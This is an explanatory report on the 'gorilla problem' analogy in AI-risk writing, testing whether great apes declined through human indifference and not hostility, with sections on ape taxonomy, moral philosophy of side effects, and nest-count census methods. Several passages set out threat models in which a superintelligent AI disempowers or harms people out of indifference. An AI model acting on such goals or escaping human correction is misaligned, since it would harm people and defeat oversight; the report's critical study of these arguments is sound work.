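# Indifference rather than hostility in humanity's treatment of great apes

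## The claim and the apes it concerns

The great apes, humanity's closest living relatives, are chimpanzees, bonobos, two species of gorilla and three species of orangutan. Biologists class humans as great apes too, but writers on conservation usually use the term only for these seven species, as this report does. Wild great apes live in equatorial Africa and on Borneo and Sumatra. Their numbers have fallen steeply as people have spread into their forests.

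Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often cite that decline. On their account, people wanted land, timber and food, had the power to take them, and cared little about the animals that lived there. They did not hate the apes or set out to destroy them. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might treat people in much the same way. The comparison appeals partly because it answers the common objection that a machine would have no reason to hate anyone. If people caused the apes' decline without hating them, a machine could also harm people without hating them.

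### The seven species

| Species | Where it lives in the wild | Red List category |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee (*Pan troglodytes*) | Forest and woodland from Senegal in the west to Tanzania in the east | Endangered |
| Bonobo (*Pan paniscus*) | Democratic Republic of Congo, south of the Congo River | Endangered |
| Western gorilla (*Gorilla gorilla*) | West-central Africa, including Nigeria, Cameroon, Gabon and the Republic of Congo | Critically Endangered |
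| Eastern gorilla (*Gorilla beringei*) | Eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, Rwanda and Uganda | Critically Endangered |
| Bornean orangutan (*Pongo pygmaeus*) | Borneo | Critically Endangered |
| Sumatran orangutan (*Pongo abelii*) | Northern Sumatra | Critically Endangered |
| Tapanuli orangutan (*Pongo tapanuliensis*) | Northern Sumatra, in the Batang Toru forest and a peat swamp about 32 kilometres away | Critically Endangered |

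Zoologists settled on this list only recently. They recognised two species of gorilla in 2001 and, according to Mongabay's *Orangutan Day* (2026), described the Tapanuli orangutan in 2017. Most of the species are divided into subspecies. Re:wild's *The world's 25 most endangered primates 2023–2025* counts four kinds of chimpanzee, four of gorilla and six of orangutan, as well as the bonobo. These distinctions matter because neighbouring subspecies can fare very differently. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) reports that, of the eastern gorilla's two subspecies, the mountain gorilla has grown in number for decades, while Grauer's gorilla has suffered heavy losses over much of its range.

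The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) rates species' risk of extinction on its Red List. An Endangered species faces a very high risk of extinction in the wild, and a Critically Endangered one faces an extremely high risk. Assessors apply numerical rules on population size, range and rate of decline, as Williamson explains in *Gorillas on the IUCN Red List of Threatened Species*. A species qualifies as Critically Endangered if its population falls by more than 80 per cent over three generations, and may qualify if fewer than 250 mature animals remain. Its category is therefore a poor guide to how many animals are left. At the time of Williamson's article, Grauer's gorillas outnumbered mountain gorillas but had the worse rating because poachers were killing them so fast.

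Sources disagree about the table's entry for the eastern gorilla. Mongabay's *Ebola, twins and women-led conservation* (2026) lists it as Endangered. But Plumptre, Robbins and Williamson (2016) rated it Critically Endangered in their IUCN assessment, and Levy's *The Precarious Existence of Critically Endangered Gorillas* (2026) gives the same rating. The milder rating may have come from the mountain gorilla, which is Endangered when assessed on its own.

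Great apes breed slowly. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *멸종 위기 '오랑우탄'…다음은 우리일 수 있다*, puts the gap between an orangutan's births at about seven to nine years; for chimpanzees and gorillas it is more like four to six. A female orangutan who bred for thirty years at eight-year intervals would bear about four young, two of them daughters on average. If one daughter died before breeding, the mother would only have replaced herself. In such a population, a few extra deaths each year can turn slow growth into slow decline. Mitani, Abwe and colleagues (2024), in *Future coexistence with great apes will require major changes to policy*, note that even hunters with rudimentary methods can kill apes faster than the survivors replace them. People could therefore wipe out the apes without mounting a campaign against them or even paying much attention.

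IUCN's *Four out of six great apes one step away from extinction*, from 2016, states without qualification that killing or capturing great apes is illegal. Mitani and colleagues are more careful, saying that most countries have laws against hunting them but that the authorities often enforce those laws poorly. The researchers' explanations include ignorance of the law, too few wildlife staff, corruption, a lack of prosecutions and armed conflict. CITES, the treaty on trade in wildlife, also bars international commercial trade in all great apes.

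Such laws are evidence that a society neither hates apes nor ignores them completely. Weak enforcement might suggest that the concern is shallow, but some of it results from poverty and war, which reveal little about how people feel about apes. The laws' coverage is also incomplete. Most great apes now live outside protected areas, according to Mitani and colleagues, and a ban on shooting apes does not by itself protect the trees they live in.

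### How AI writers put the claim

The best-known versions are mainly about power. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide audience, used gorillas as an example in a 2015 interview with NPR. According to *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (Brock, 2026), he said that human intelligence accounts for human power over other animals, so the fate of gorillas depends on what humans do, and that machines that exceeded human intelligence could be very powerful relative to humans. His point would hold even if people adored gorillas, since protected animals depend on humans as much as hunted ones do.

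The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the idea its usual name, the "gorilla problem", in *Human Compatible* (2019). In Russell's account, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans some ten million years ago, and gorillas now have essentially no future beyond the one humans allow them. Russell defines the problem as whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains machines much more intelligent than they are. Others have since adopted the phrase, and Project Syndicate's *Which AI Risks Matter?* opens with it and the same evolutionary history. The worry there is also about who decides, and Russell's question leaves open whether the one who decides is cruel, careless or kind.

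Lyle Cantor's essay "Russell, Bostrom and the Risk of AI", excerpted at length on the blog Afflictor, is partly about why chimpanzees are dwindling even though they are very intelligent by the standards of other animals. Cantor compares human civilisation to a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. "We don't hate chimps or the other animals whose habitats we are rearranging", Cantor writes; people see more valuable uses for the earth and water that chimpanzees need. Cantor argues that the human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and otherwise much like it, and that this modest difference was enough to put chimpanzees at people's mercy. Since an AI might think millions of times faster than a person, Cantor asks why people should expect to fare any better than chimpanzees have.

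The most quotable version of the claim comes from a short Big Think video, *We Need to Create a Skynet that Shares Our Goals*. The speaker, Jaan Tallinn, is the Estonian programmer who wrote the peer-to-peer software behind Kazaa and Skype. He says that gorillas could save themselves only by ganging up on humans, which they cannot do, and that "humans have not conspired against gorillas. We just don't care about them enough." Big Think's author page, *Jaan Tallinn*, carries the clip's closing line. Cantor attributes the suffering of chimpanzees to people who don't hate them but have better uses for the land, whereas Tallinn's "enough" leaves room for people to care somewhat about gorillas. If a little care loses out whenever something more valuable is at stake, an AI that cared a little about people might be nearly as dangerous as one that did not care at all.

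In September 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the comparison a less familiar ending. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Researcher Claims Humanity Will Be Placed in 'Zoos' for 'Scientific Purposes'* (2026), he warned that humanity could lose its habitat as AI systems reshaped the world, and that the remaining people might survive as a protected curiosity, like animals in a zoo. Habitat loss is the sort of harm Cantor described, damage done in pursuit of something else. Zoo captivity is different because a zookeeper wants the animals. Apes have experienced both, so a fair test of the analogy has to consider them separately.

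An older sentence that doesn't mention apes underlies all these versions. In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else. The ape comparison gives a historical example of this general claim. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, surveyed the debate and concluded that nearly all informed accounts locate the danger in indifference and dismiss malevolent movie robots as a fantasy that projects human traits onto machines. An indifferent agent can harm others either by using them or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Yudkowsky's sentence describes the first kind of harm, so the AI's victim is closer to an ape shot for meat than to one whose forest is cleared for a plantation.

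Some who use the comparison acknowledge its limits. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls it the "second species" argument. Its premise is that advanced AIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and its conclusion is that this is scary. Carlsmith's shortest version is that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. Carlsmith likes this as an aid to intuition but says it is very far from airtight.

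### Three parts that evidence can test

An aid to intuition cannot be right or wrong, but the claim underneath it can. It has three parts:

1. Great apes declined because of what humans did.
2. Hostility towards apes was not the reason.
3. The same pattern could hold between a powerful AI and people.

Human responsibility for the decline would look doubtful if most of the losses had come from events in which people had no hand, or if apes had declined as fast in places people left alone as elsewhere. Natural disasters and epidemics are the obvious candidates for such events. Mongabay reports that an Ebola outbreak in the Republic of Congo in 2002 and 2003 killed around 5,000 western lowland gorillas, which nobody planned or profited from. One would need to know how much of the total decline such events explain, and how far human activity made them more likely or worse. Other evidence would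 narrow the claim without refuting it. Ape numbers do not always fall when people live nearby, as Mitani and colleagues point out, and orangutans seem to have survived for thousands of years in landscapes that people had altered. If so, the cause is particular things people do, on a particular scale, rather than human dominance alone. Mountain gorilla numbers rose when people changed how they treated the animals, as one would expect if human conduct had been driving the numbers down.

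Motive is harder to establish, because a killing doesn't reveal what the killer felt. Even a deliberate killing need not be hostile. Williamson writes that people slaughtered thousands of Grauer's gorillas to feed illegal miners in eastern Congo; the hunters meant to kill them, but for food. Killing that brought no meat, captives, safety or land would count against this part of the claim, especially if the killers spent money or effort on it. A policy of wiping apes out only to make them suffer or disappear would count heavily against it.

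The second part can be true even if the stronger statement that usually accompanies it is false, because people who did not hate apes were not necessarily indifferent to them. Mitani and colleagues cite spending of over one billion US dollars to protect orangutans between 2000 and 2019. Such spending is evidence against the strict reading of indifference, in which the animals' welfare counts for nothing, but it does not undermine Tallinn's qualifier, "enough". Cantor and Tallinn also both write as if humanity were one agent with one attitude. A shopper who has never thought about where palm oil comes from, a farmer guarding a crop, a poacher and a park ranger have different attitudes to apes, and the evidence might support indifference for the shopper and something quite different for the farmer.

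Data on ape populations cannot settle whether the comparison extends to AI. Tallinn argues that if people create an AI that does not care about them and is better at bringing about the future it wants, people will lose. The ape record can help show whether that outcome would follow, because it can show whether a more powerful species that lacks enough concern for a weaker one does severe harm without malice. It cannot show that people will create such an AI. Brock presses this objection, arguing that the gorilla comparison gives listeners a picture of helplessness without establishing which abilities would let a machine make people that helpless, or how being good at tasks would turn into power over people who may resist. Carlsmith concedes in passing that people get to build the new species, whereas no gorilla had any say in what humans would be like. Good evidence that developers can reliably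 make AI systems care about people, or can keep the power to stop and correct them, would count against this part of the claim. So would evidence that superior intelligence does not bring control over people.

The parts of the claim can fail separately, so the failure of one doesn't disprove the others. If historians found that hatred had driven much of the killing of apes, AI writers would lose their favourite example, but an indifferent AI would be no safer. Even if the history is as Cantor and Tallinn describe it, the argument about AI still needs its own evidence about what such systems will want and how much power they will have.

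## How to tell hostility, use, removal and side effect apart

A logger, a meat hunter and a farmer can each cause an orangutan's death. In such cases, it is easy to confuse the person's attitude, meaning how much the ape's welfare matters to them, with the role the harm plays in their plans. That role can take four forms.

| Way of causing harm | What the person is after | Example |
|---|---|---|
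| Side effect | Something else, which the harm does nothing to bring about | A logger fells the trees an orangutan feeds in |
| Use | The ape itself | A hunter shoots it for meat |
| Removal | The ape's absence, because it is a threat or in the way | A farmer shoots it to save a fruit crop |
| Hostile harm | The harm, for its own sake | Someone kills it because they want it to suffer or die |

An indifferent person gives an ape's welfare no weight, for or against. Such a person could still harm apes through use, through removal or as a side effect. Of the four kinds of harm, indifference rules out only hostile harm, because wanting an animal to suffer means giving its welfare a negative weight.

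A death by use or removal doesn't show that the killer was indifferent, since people also use and remove victims they care about. *Nonresponsible Killers* (McMahan 2018) describes someone who kills one innocent person as a means of saving many others, but who would not do it to save only a few and would make a substantial sacrifice to make the death painless. A farmer might likewise shoot an orangutan and hate doing it. Hatred doesn't always lead to hostile harm either, since a logger who loathes apes may clear a forest purely for the timber. Classifying a death as use or removal therefore shows only that hostility isn't needed to explain it. Finding out how much the killer cared requires knowing what he would have given up to spare the animal.

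### Double effect and Quinn's distinction

Philosophers developed most of these distinctions while arguing about when it is permissible to cause a death. According to the doctrine of double effect, a person may sometimes cause harm as an unintended side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that self-defence can have two effects, saving one's own life and killing the attacker, and that the defender intends only the first. In the usual modern example, one pilot bombs civilians to break the enemy's will, and another bombs a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. Even if both kill the same number of people, supporters of the doctrine condemn the first pilot and may excuse the second.

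The doctrine of double effect deals mainly with harm caused as a means or as a side effect, which is where people disagree. Hardly anyone disputes that harm wanted for its own sake is wrong, except perhaps where the victim deserves it, as McMahan (1994) points out in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*.

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989), Warren Quinn divided harm intended as a means into use, where agency "benefits from the presence of the victim", and removal, where it "aims to remove an obstacle or difficulty that the victim presents". As McMahan explains, the agent intends the harm as a means in both cases, but only use requires the victim to be there. Quinn suggested that fatal use might be harder to justify than fatal removal, which philosophers still debate. *On Killing Threats as a Means* (2015), for instance, accepts that the distinction looks plausible but denies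 that it is enough to explain why people may kill innocent threats. The distinction can still be used to classify the reasons apes died without settling which kind of killing is harder to justify.

Quinn also thought that the way someone causes harm reveals an attitude. He wrote that anyone who deliberately involves victims in a plan that works through their involvement must treat them "as if they were then and there for his purposes". If he was right, a hunter takes an attitude to apes that a logger does not. That attitude is a presumption that the animal is available for use, which is very different from hatred and compatible with giving the animal's welfare no weight.

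Some critics doubt that the way people cause harm reveals even this much. Steinhoff (2018), in *Wild Goose Chase*, rejects Quinn's claim about attitudes, and Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, offer a case that resembles forest clearance. To save some valuable books from a bomb, people carry it across a library to the table where a woman named Mary is working, and run. Mary's death is of no use to them, and Fischer and his co-authors think this is one reason their treatment of her seems so objectionable. They conclude that people can fail to respect their victims whether they use them or harm them as a side effect. By the same reasoning, a company that clears a forest without asking what lives there may regard apes no more highly than a poacher does.

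### The absence test

A simple question sorts most cases: if the ape had not been there, would the agent have been better off, worse off or unaffected?

- A logger would have been unaffected, because the timber is worth the same with or without apes in it. The harm is a side effect.
- A meat hunter would have been worse off and might have gone home with nothing. The harm is use.
- A farmer guarding fruit would have been better off, with more fruit to sell and no night watch to keep. The harm is removal.

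The question is how the agent's project would fare if the ape were absent but the forest and everything else stayed the same. The answer can differ for two apes in the same hunt. A trafficker who shoots a mother to take her infant would be worse off if there were no infant and better off if he had found the infant alone, so he is using the infant and removing the mother.

To identify hostility, we also have to ask whether someone would still want to harm apes if they could get the meat, safety or land in another way. Asking whether they would be better off without apes is not enough, because someone who enjoyed tormenting apes would be worse off, like the hunter, and someone who simply wanted a district rid of them would be better off, like the farmer. If equally cheap pork would stop the hunter, he was after food. If it would not, he may want a trophy, prestige or a medicine that he believes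 only apes can supply, all of which are still use. Hostility is the remaining explanation when no such benefit can account for the killing.

Walen (2014), in *Transcending the Means Principle*, uses a similar idea to explain why using people is harder to justify than harming them as a side effect. Walen asks whether respecting a victim's claim would stop an agent from doing something that would be permissible if the victim were absent. For victims of side effects, the answer is usually yes. An ape that would die when the trees fall stands in the way only of a logger who respects its claim or must obey a law that protects it. It makes no difference to an indifferent logger whom no law restrains, so Walen's answer is consistent with the logger's.

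A wildlife law can therefore give a company a motive for removal. If officials refuse to license logging wherever apes live, the company would be better off without the apes, and the absence test no longer settles whether it harms them by removal or as a side effect. In McMahan's example, someone fleeing a murderer must cross a narrow, wobbly bridge on which an innocent hiker is standing. Shaking the bridge to tip her off is removal, whereas running across while foreseeing that she will fall kills her as a side effect. A company that sends in bulldozers regardless of the law and the apes is like the runner, and one that has the apes shot before the inspectors arrive is like the person who shakes the bridge. In such cases one has to ask whether the harm itself helped the agent, as well as whether the victim's absence would have.

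Walen later gave up the absence version and, in *The Restricting Claims Principle Revisited*, asked instead whether the victim's claims concern property that the agent needs to use. A logger does not need the apes but does need their forest. The usual account of habitat loss calls the apes' deaths incidental, which assumes that the forest was the logger's to cut. Anyone who thinks that apes have a claim to the places they live in will see clearance as taking something from them. The logger's motive is the same on either view, so the disagreement is about how bad the act is, not whether it was hostile.

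### How many apes survive indifference

The following illustration uses invented numbers to compare attitudes in a case where all the harm comes from clearing land. A forest has 150 plots with ten apes on each. The profit from clearing a plot runs from 100 for the best down to -49 for the worst, in steps of one. A single agent owns the whole forest and counts each ape lost as a cost equal to its concern weight, measured in the same units as profit. It therefore clears a plot only when

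profit − (10 × concern weight) > 0.

With a weight of 0, the agent clears the 100 plots that make a profit and leaves 50 plots, which hold 500 apes. With a weight of 2, losing the apes on a plot counts as a loss of 20, so the agent stops clearing when the profit falls to 20 and leaves 700 apes. With a weight of -2, losing them counts as a gain of 20, so the agent keeps clearing until the financial loss reaches 20 and leaves 300 apes.

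Now raise the profit on every plot by 50, as a new road or a higher price for palm oil might do.

| Concern weight per ape | Apes left at the original profits | Apes left when every profit rises by 50 |
|---|---|---|
| -2 (hostile) | 300 | 0 |
| 0 (indifferent) | 500 | 0 |
| 2 (caring) | 700 | 200 |

Under indifference, apes survive only where clearing the land is unprofitable. The 500 survivors in the original forest lived because their land was poor, not because the owner showed restraint. When that land became worth clearing, they all disappeared, although the owner's attitude had not changed. Mild concern saves some apes, but it saves fewer as profits grow. To leave 700 apes at the higher profits, the caring agent would need a weight of 7 instead of 2. How much care is "enough", in Tallinn's word, therefore depends on what else people could do with the land.

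The illustration also shows that an agent reveals hostility by spending money to harm apes, and care by giving up money to spare them. At the original profits, the hostile agent clears 19 plots at a loss, spending 190 in total to get rid of apes. The caring agent leaves 20 profitable plots uncleared and forgoes 210, about 4 per cent of the 5,050 that the indifferent agent earns. At the higher profits every plot is profitable, so the hostile agent can clear them all without a loss and behaves exactly like the indifferent one. Where clearing land is very profitable, we therefore cannot tell hatred from indifference by counting the surviving apes.

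A healthy ape population doesn't prove concern either. Suppose profits are at their original levels and tourists will pay 30 to see the apes on any uncleared plot. An agent with a weight of 0 now clears only the plots worth more than 30 and leaves 800 apes, 100 more than the caring agent left when there were no tourists. It protects them because they are useful to it, which is also why a hunter shoots them.

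### Harm that people foresee, or ought to

A logger can know that apes will die when the trees come down without intending their deaths. R. A. Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, distinguishes in *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* between the effects an agent acts to bring about and the side effects she only expects. Duff adds that she might even want a side effect, as long as she does not act to produce it. For example, a planter who is hostile to orangutans might be pleased to see them go from land he would have cleared anyway, but the harm to them is still a side effect.

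People can abuse this distinction by describing their aims too narrowly. In an example from Philippa Foot, which Fischer and colleagues discuss, a party of cave explorers is trapped by rising flood water because a fat companion is stuck in the only exit. If they used dynamite, they could claim that they never meant to kill him, "only to blast him out of the cave". A farmer could likewise claim that he meant only to stop the orangutan from eating his durians. Quinn answered that we don't have to settle whether the agent wanted the death. The farmer's case counts as removal because he deliberately did something to the orangutan, his plan worked through what he did to it, and the animal died as a result. The logger's plan, by contrast, doesn't require him to do anything to an ape.

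Calling a harm a side effect does not excuse it, even under the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine and plead that the death was merely foreseen. The good must be in proportion to the harm, and plausible versions of the doctrine also require the agent to look for less harmful ways of achieving it. Michael Walzer, writing about war, argued that soldiers must accept extra risk or give up some advantage to reduce the harm they foresee. An indifferent agent has no reason of its own to do this, so it will not spare the apes if that requires any sacrifice, unless someone else gives it an incentive.

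Disapproval can also distort the classification. Joshua Knobe found in experiments that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone diverting a runaway trolley, which then kills a workman. People tend to call his death a side effect if the aim was to save five others, but intended if the aim was to save a rare wildflower. Readers who think palm oil is a poor reason to clear a forest may therefore conclude too quickly that planters meant to kill the apes in it. The absence test gives some protection against this because its answer doesn't depend on whether the project was worthwhile.

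Some people could have foreseen the harm but did not. *In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich, 2023) describes a lifeguard, Anne, who fails to revive a drowning infant because she never learned the right procedure. She had slipped out of her training for a smoke, aware that she might miss something important. Anne wanted the infant to live. If she is to blame, it is for risking other people's lives earlier, when she left the training.

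A company that never surveys a forest before clearing it is in a similar position, and the harm that follows is still a side effect, but its reason for not looking matters. The managers may have skipped the survey because the result would have made no difference to them, which is the clearest case of indifference. Or they may have skipped it because finding apes would have obliged them to stop, put off customers or troubled their consciences. In that case somebody cared about apes, and the managers avoided finding out how that concern would affect them.

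Most people whose purchases affect apes have never made a decision about apes. A shopper who hasn't heard that palm oil plantations replace forest behaves like one who knows and doesn't mind. Telling shoppers the facts would help distinguish ignorance from indifference. A shopper who then changes brands had a positive concern weight all along but no occasion to act on it, while one who keeps buying the same biscuits didn't have much concern.

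### Whether humanity has an attitude

An ape's death may involve a buyer, a trading company, a government that grants the licence, and a hunter or driver who does the work. Philosophers who write about self-defence have studied simpler cases to work out whom a victim may resist. In one case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), a man holds someone down in a bathtub and offers $20 to anyone who will help drown them. 110 people each pour in a litre of water, although 100 litres would be enough, so no single helper changes the outcome. Yet many people think the victim could permissibly kill one of the helpers if that were the only way to escape.

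In this case, the man in charge wants the victim dead, while the helpers may want only the $20, so he is hostile and they may be indifferent. With apes, there may be no hostile organiser, only a crowd of people who each add a little to a harm that none of them wanted. Most of these people also know less than the helpers, who can see who is in the bath as they pour in the water.

How we classify one person's harm to apes can sometimes depend on whether they share another person's plan. Bazargan-Forward, in *Complicity*, argues that people can be liable for what others do because of how their agency is related, not only because of what they cause. The encyclopedia's example is a bank robber's lookout who falls asleep. He contributes nothing to the robbery, but he joined it intending to do his part. A trader who orders gorilla meat shares the hunter's plan in this sense, so his harm to apes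 also counts as use, even though he doesn't shoot them himself. Someone who buys a garden chair shares no plan to harm apes with the people who felled the tree, so for the buyer the harm is a remote side effect.

Companies and governments have procedures for making decisions, and their minutes, budgets and orders show what they were trying to do and what they were willing to fund. It makes sense to ask whether a ministry was indifferent to apes, even if some of its officials loved them. Humanity as a whole has no such procedure, so its "attitude" can only be a summary of what many people and institutions did, and such a summary can mislead.

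Suppose that 150 different people own the plots in the invented forest, and that caring owners with a weight of 2 alternate with hostile owners with a weight of -2 down the list from the most profitable plot to the least. At the original profits, the caring owners leave 350 apes and the hostile owners leave 150. The total of 500 is the same as a single indifferent owner would leave, so an observer who saw only the total would attribute it to indifference, although none of the owners is indifferent. If every profit then rises by 50, the single indifferent owner would leave no apes, whereas the 150 owners would leave 100, all on plots with caring owners.

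## Measuring the decline and assigning it to causes

In real forests, unlike the invented one, researchers have to estimate how many apes live on each plot and why they die. They usually do this without seeing an ape, because great apes live at low densities in thick vegetation and many avoid people. Every weaned ape builds a nest of branches or other plants to sleep in each night and seldom reuses it. Nests can stay visible for months, and most estimates of how many apes are left come from counting them.

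### From nests to apes

Surveyors walk straight lines, called transects, through the forest and record each nest they see and its distance from the line. They miss more of the distant nests, so they use the recorded distances to work out how wide a strip they effectively searched. Dividing the number of nests by the strip's area gives the nest density.

That density is far higher than the density of apes, because each ape has many nests standing at once. An ape that builds one nest a day, in a forest where nests last 100 days, will have about 100 of them. The conversion is therefore:

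apes per km² = nests per km² ÷ (nests an ape builds per day × days a nest lasts)

In *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees*, Strindberg, Maisels and colleagues (2018) used a rate of 1.09 nests per chimpanzee per day and an average nest lifetime of 113.6 days for western equatorial Africa, which comes to about 124 standing nests per animal. Suppose surveyors walk 50 kilometres of transect and effectively search 20 metres on each side, covering 2 square kilometres. If they find 250 nests, the density is 125 nests, or about 1.01 chimpanzees, per square kilometre. At that density, a forest of 1,000 square kilometres would hold about 1,010 chimpanzees.

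The least reliable number in this calculation is usually the lifetime of a nest, which varies with the rain, the kind of tree and how the ape built it. Average lifetimes for chimpanzee nests in Strindberg and colleagues' region ran from 80.6 to 173.3 days, depending on rainfall. With the same 250 nests, the shorter lifetime gives 1,423 chimpanzees and the longer one gives 662. *Updating Chimpanzee Nesting Data at Mount Assirik (Niokolo Koba National Park, Senegal)* lists lifetimes from across Africa, including 91 days at Taï in Côte d'Ivoire and 194 days at Haut Niger in Guinea. Using the Taï figure at Haut Niger would give an estimate more than twice the true number of chimpanzees.

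Nest lifetimes can also change within one forest, which is a more serious problem for measuring trends. Bessone, Booto and colleagues (2021), in *No time to rest*, followed 1,511 bonobo nests at LuiKotale in the Democratic Republic of Congo, visiting them weekly until they fell apart. Nests lasted 87.5 days on average in 2003–2007 and 106.7 days in 2016–2018. Rainfall had declined in the meantime, and the researchers suspect that the bonobos had also begun building sturdier nests because more of the rain came in storms. A surveyor who used the old lifetime in the later period would overestimate the population by 22 per cent, so if the population had fallen by 18 per cent, the two surveys would show no change. Lifetimes can shift even more from one year to the next. Bessone and colleagues calculate that using the previous year's figure for a survey in 2005 would have raised the estimate from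 30 bonobos to 48.

Nest counts leave out infants, which sleep with their mothers. Where gorillas and chimpanzees share a forest, surveyors have to decide which species built each nest. Strindberg and colleagues did this for older nests with statistical models that were right more than 95 per cent of the time when tested on nests of known origin. At some sites, researchers avoid converting nest counts into ape numbers by using DNA to tell individuals apart.

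### How many apes are left

Nobody surveys all the great apes at once, so any table of their numbers has to combine different years and methods. Most of the older African figures below come from CITES's *Great apes (Hominidae spp.)* (2018), a draft status report that ape specialists wrote for the wildlife-trade treaty's scientific committee. Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) gives the latest figures for mountain gorillas, and Inside Climate News' *The World’s Rarest Great Ape Is Worse Off Than We Thought* gives the number of Tapanuli orangutans shortly before a cyclone hit their forest in November 2025. *Using Deep Learning to Automate Orangutan Nest Detections on Aerial Images* is the source for the long-term decline of all three orangutan species. The round totals for Bornean and Sumatran orangutans come from IUCN's assessors in 2016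 and 2017.

| Ape | Latest estimate | Trend | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western lowland gorilla | 361,919 (2013) | Down 19.4% from 2005 to 2013 | Strindberg and colleagues |
| Cross River gorilla | Fewer than 250 mature animals (2014) | Unknown | CITES |
| Grauer's gorilla | Fewer than 7,000 (2026) | Down about 60% in about 20 years | Senckenberg |
| Mountain gorilla | 1,063 (censuses of 2015 and 2018) | Rising; early results of a new census show growth | Xinhua |
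| Central chimpanzee | 128,760 (2013) | No significant change from 2005 to 2013 | Strindberg and colleagues |
| Eastern chimpanzee | 181,000–256,000 (compiled 2018) | Down 22–45% in eastern DR Congo since the mid-1990s | CITES |
| Western chimpanzee | 18,000–65,000 (compiled 2018) | Down 80% from 1990 to 2015 | CITES |
| Nigeria-Cameroon chimpanzee | 4,400–9,345 (compiled 2018) | Expected to fall 50–80% between 1985 and 2060 | CITES |
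| Bonobo | At least 15,000–20,000 (2012) | Expected to fall by more than 50% between 2003 and 2078 | CITES |
| Bornean orangutan | Roughly 100,000 (2016) | Down more than 80% in about 75 years | IUCN; *Using Deep Learning* |
| Sumatran orangutan | Roughly 14,000 (2017) | Down more than 80% in about 75 years | IUCN; *Using Deep Learning* |
| Tapanuli orangutan | Low 700s (before November 2025) | Down more than 80% in about 75 years | Inside Climate News; *Using Deep Learning* |

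The Tapanuli total is already out of date. Meijaard, Wafiy and colleagues (2026) used satellite images to map the landslides the cyclone set off and estimated how many orangutans died in them. Their central estimate is 58, and Eos (2026) gives the range as 18 to 120.

Some of the trends in the table are partly forecasts. Researchers expect bonobo numbers to fall by half by 2078 if losses continue at even 1 per cent a year, but they have not yet observed a decline of that size. Western lowland gorillas make up close to 99 per cent of all gorillas, so any explanation of why "gorillas" are declining is mostly about them, not the better-known gorillas of the Virunga volcanoes.

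### What drives gorilla and chimpanzee numbers in western equatorial Africa

Strindberg and colleagues' study is the best example of how to use nest counts to identify the causes of decline. It combines 82 nest surveys conducted at 59 sites in Cameroon, the Central African Republic, Equatorial Guinea, Gabon and the Republic of Congo between 2003 and 2013. Field teams spent 61,000 person-days on the surveys, walked about 8,700 kilometres and recorded just over 20,000 nests.

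The researchers then fitted a statistical model relating nest density along each stretch of transect to conditions there. These included tree height, distance to the nearest road, the number of people living nearby, whether guards were present, whether local people ate apes, and whether the area had had a suspected Ebola outbreak in the previous 20 years. They used the model to predict nest density across the whole range, including unsurveyed forest, and converted the number of nests into the number of animals. They estimated that there were 361,919 gorillas, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 302,973 to 460,093, and 128,760 chimpanzees, with an interval of 114,208 to 317,039.

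For 2005 the same method gives 449,300 gorillas, so about 80.55 per cent of that number remained eight years later. If the population shrank by the same fraction *r* every year, then

(1 − *r*)⁸ = 0.8055, so *r* = 1 − 0.8055^(1/8) ≈ 0.027,

or about 2.7 per cent a year. Simply dividing 19.4 by 8 gives 2.4 per cent, which is too low because each year's loss comes out of a smaller population. A decline of 2.7 per cent may sound modest, but over three gorilla generations of 20 to 25 years it would remove between 81 and 87 per cent of the animals. That is why an ape that still numbers in the hundreds of thousands is Critically Endangered.

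Strindberg and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the number of chimpanzees, but they think it unlikely that the population was stable. The upper limit of their chimpanzee estimate is almost three times the lower one, so they can't rule out a moderate decline. There is also a good reason why gorillas might have fared worse. Chimpanzees split into small parties and slip away, whereas gorillas travel in groups of about ten with a single adult male, who tends to stand and defend the others. A hunter with a gun can therefore kill several gorillas, and if he kills the male and the group breaks up, other males may kill its infants.

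The researchers ranked the conditions by how well each helped to predict where the apes were.

| Rank | Gorillas | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guards | Whether people eat chimpanzees |
| 2 | Ebola | Height of the trees |
| 3 | Distance to a road | Ebola |
| 4 | Height of the trees | Overall human influence |
| 5 | Year of survey | Guards |
| 6 | Human population density | Steepness of the ground |
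| 7 | Whether people eat gorillas | Elevation |
| 8 | Elevation | |

The coefficients published by Strindberg and colleagues imply that, other things being equal, guarded forest has about twice as many gorilla nests as unguarded forest and about one and a half times as many chimpanzee nests. Yet guards protected only 23 per cent of the two apes' range, and about 59 per cent of the gorillas lived in unguarded areas.

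The most revealing result is that gorillas become scarcer closer to roads in unguarded forest but more common closer to roads in guarded forest. The increase in guarded forest is probably because gorillas like the herbs that grow where road-building has let in the light. If the density of gorilla nests in a guarded forest in the Republic of Congo, half a kilometre from a road, is set at 100, the model predicts a density of about 48 in similar unguarded forest 25 kilometres from a road and about 31 at half a kilometre. Chimpanzees also become much scarcer near roads in unguarded forest, but in guarded forest the distance to a road makes no significant difference.

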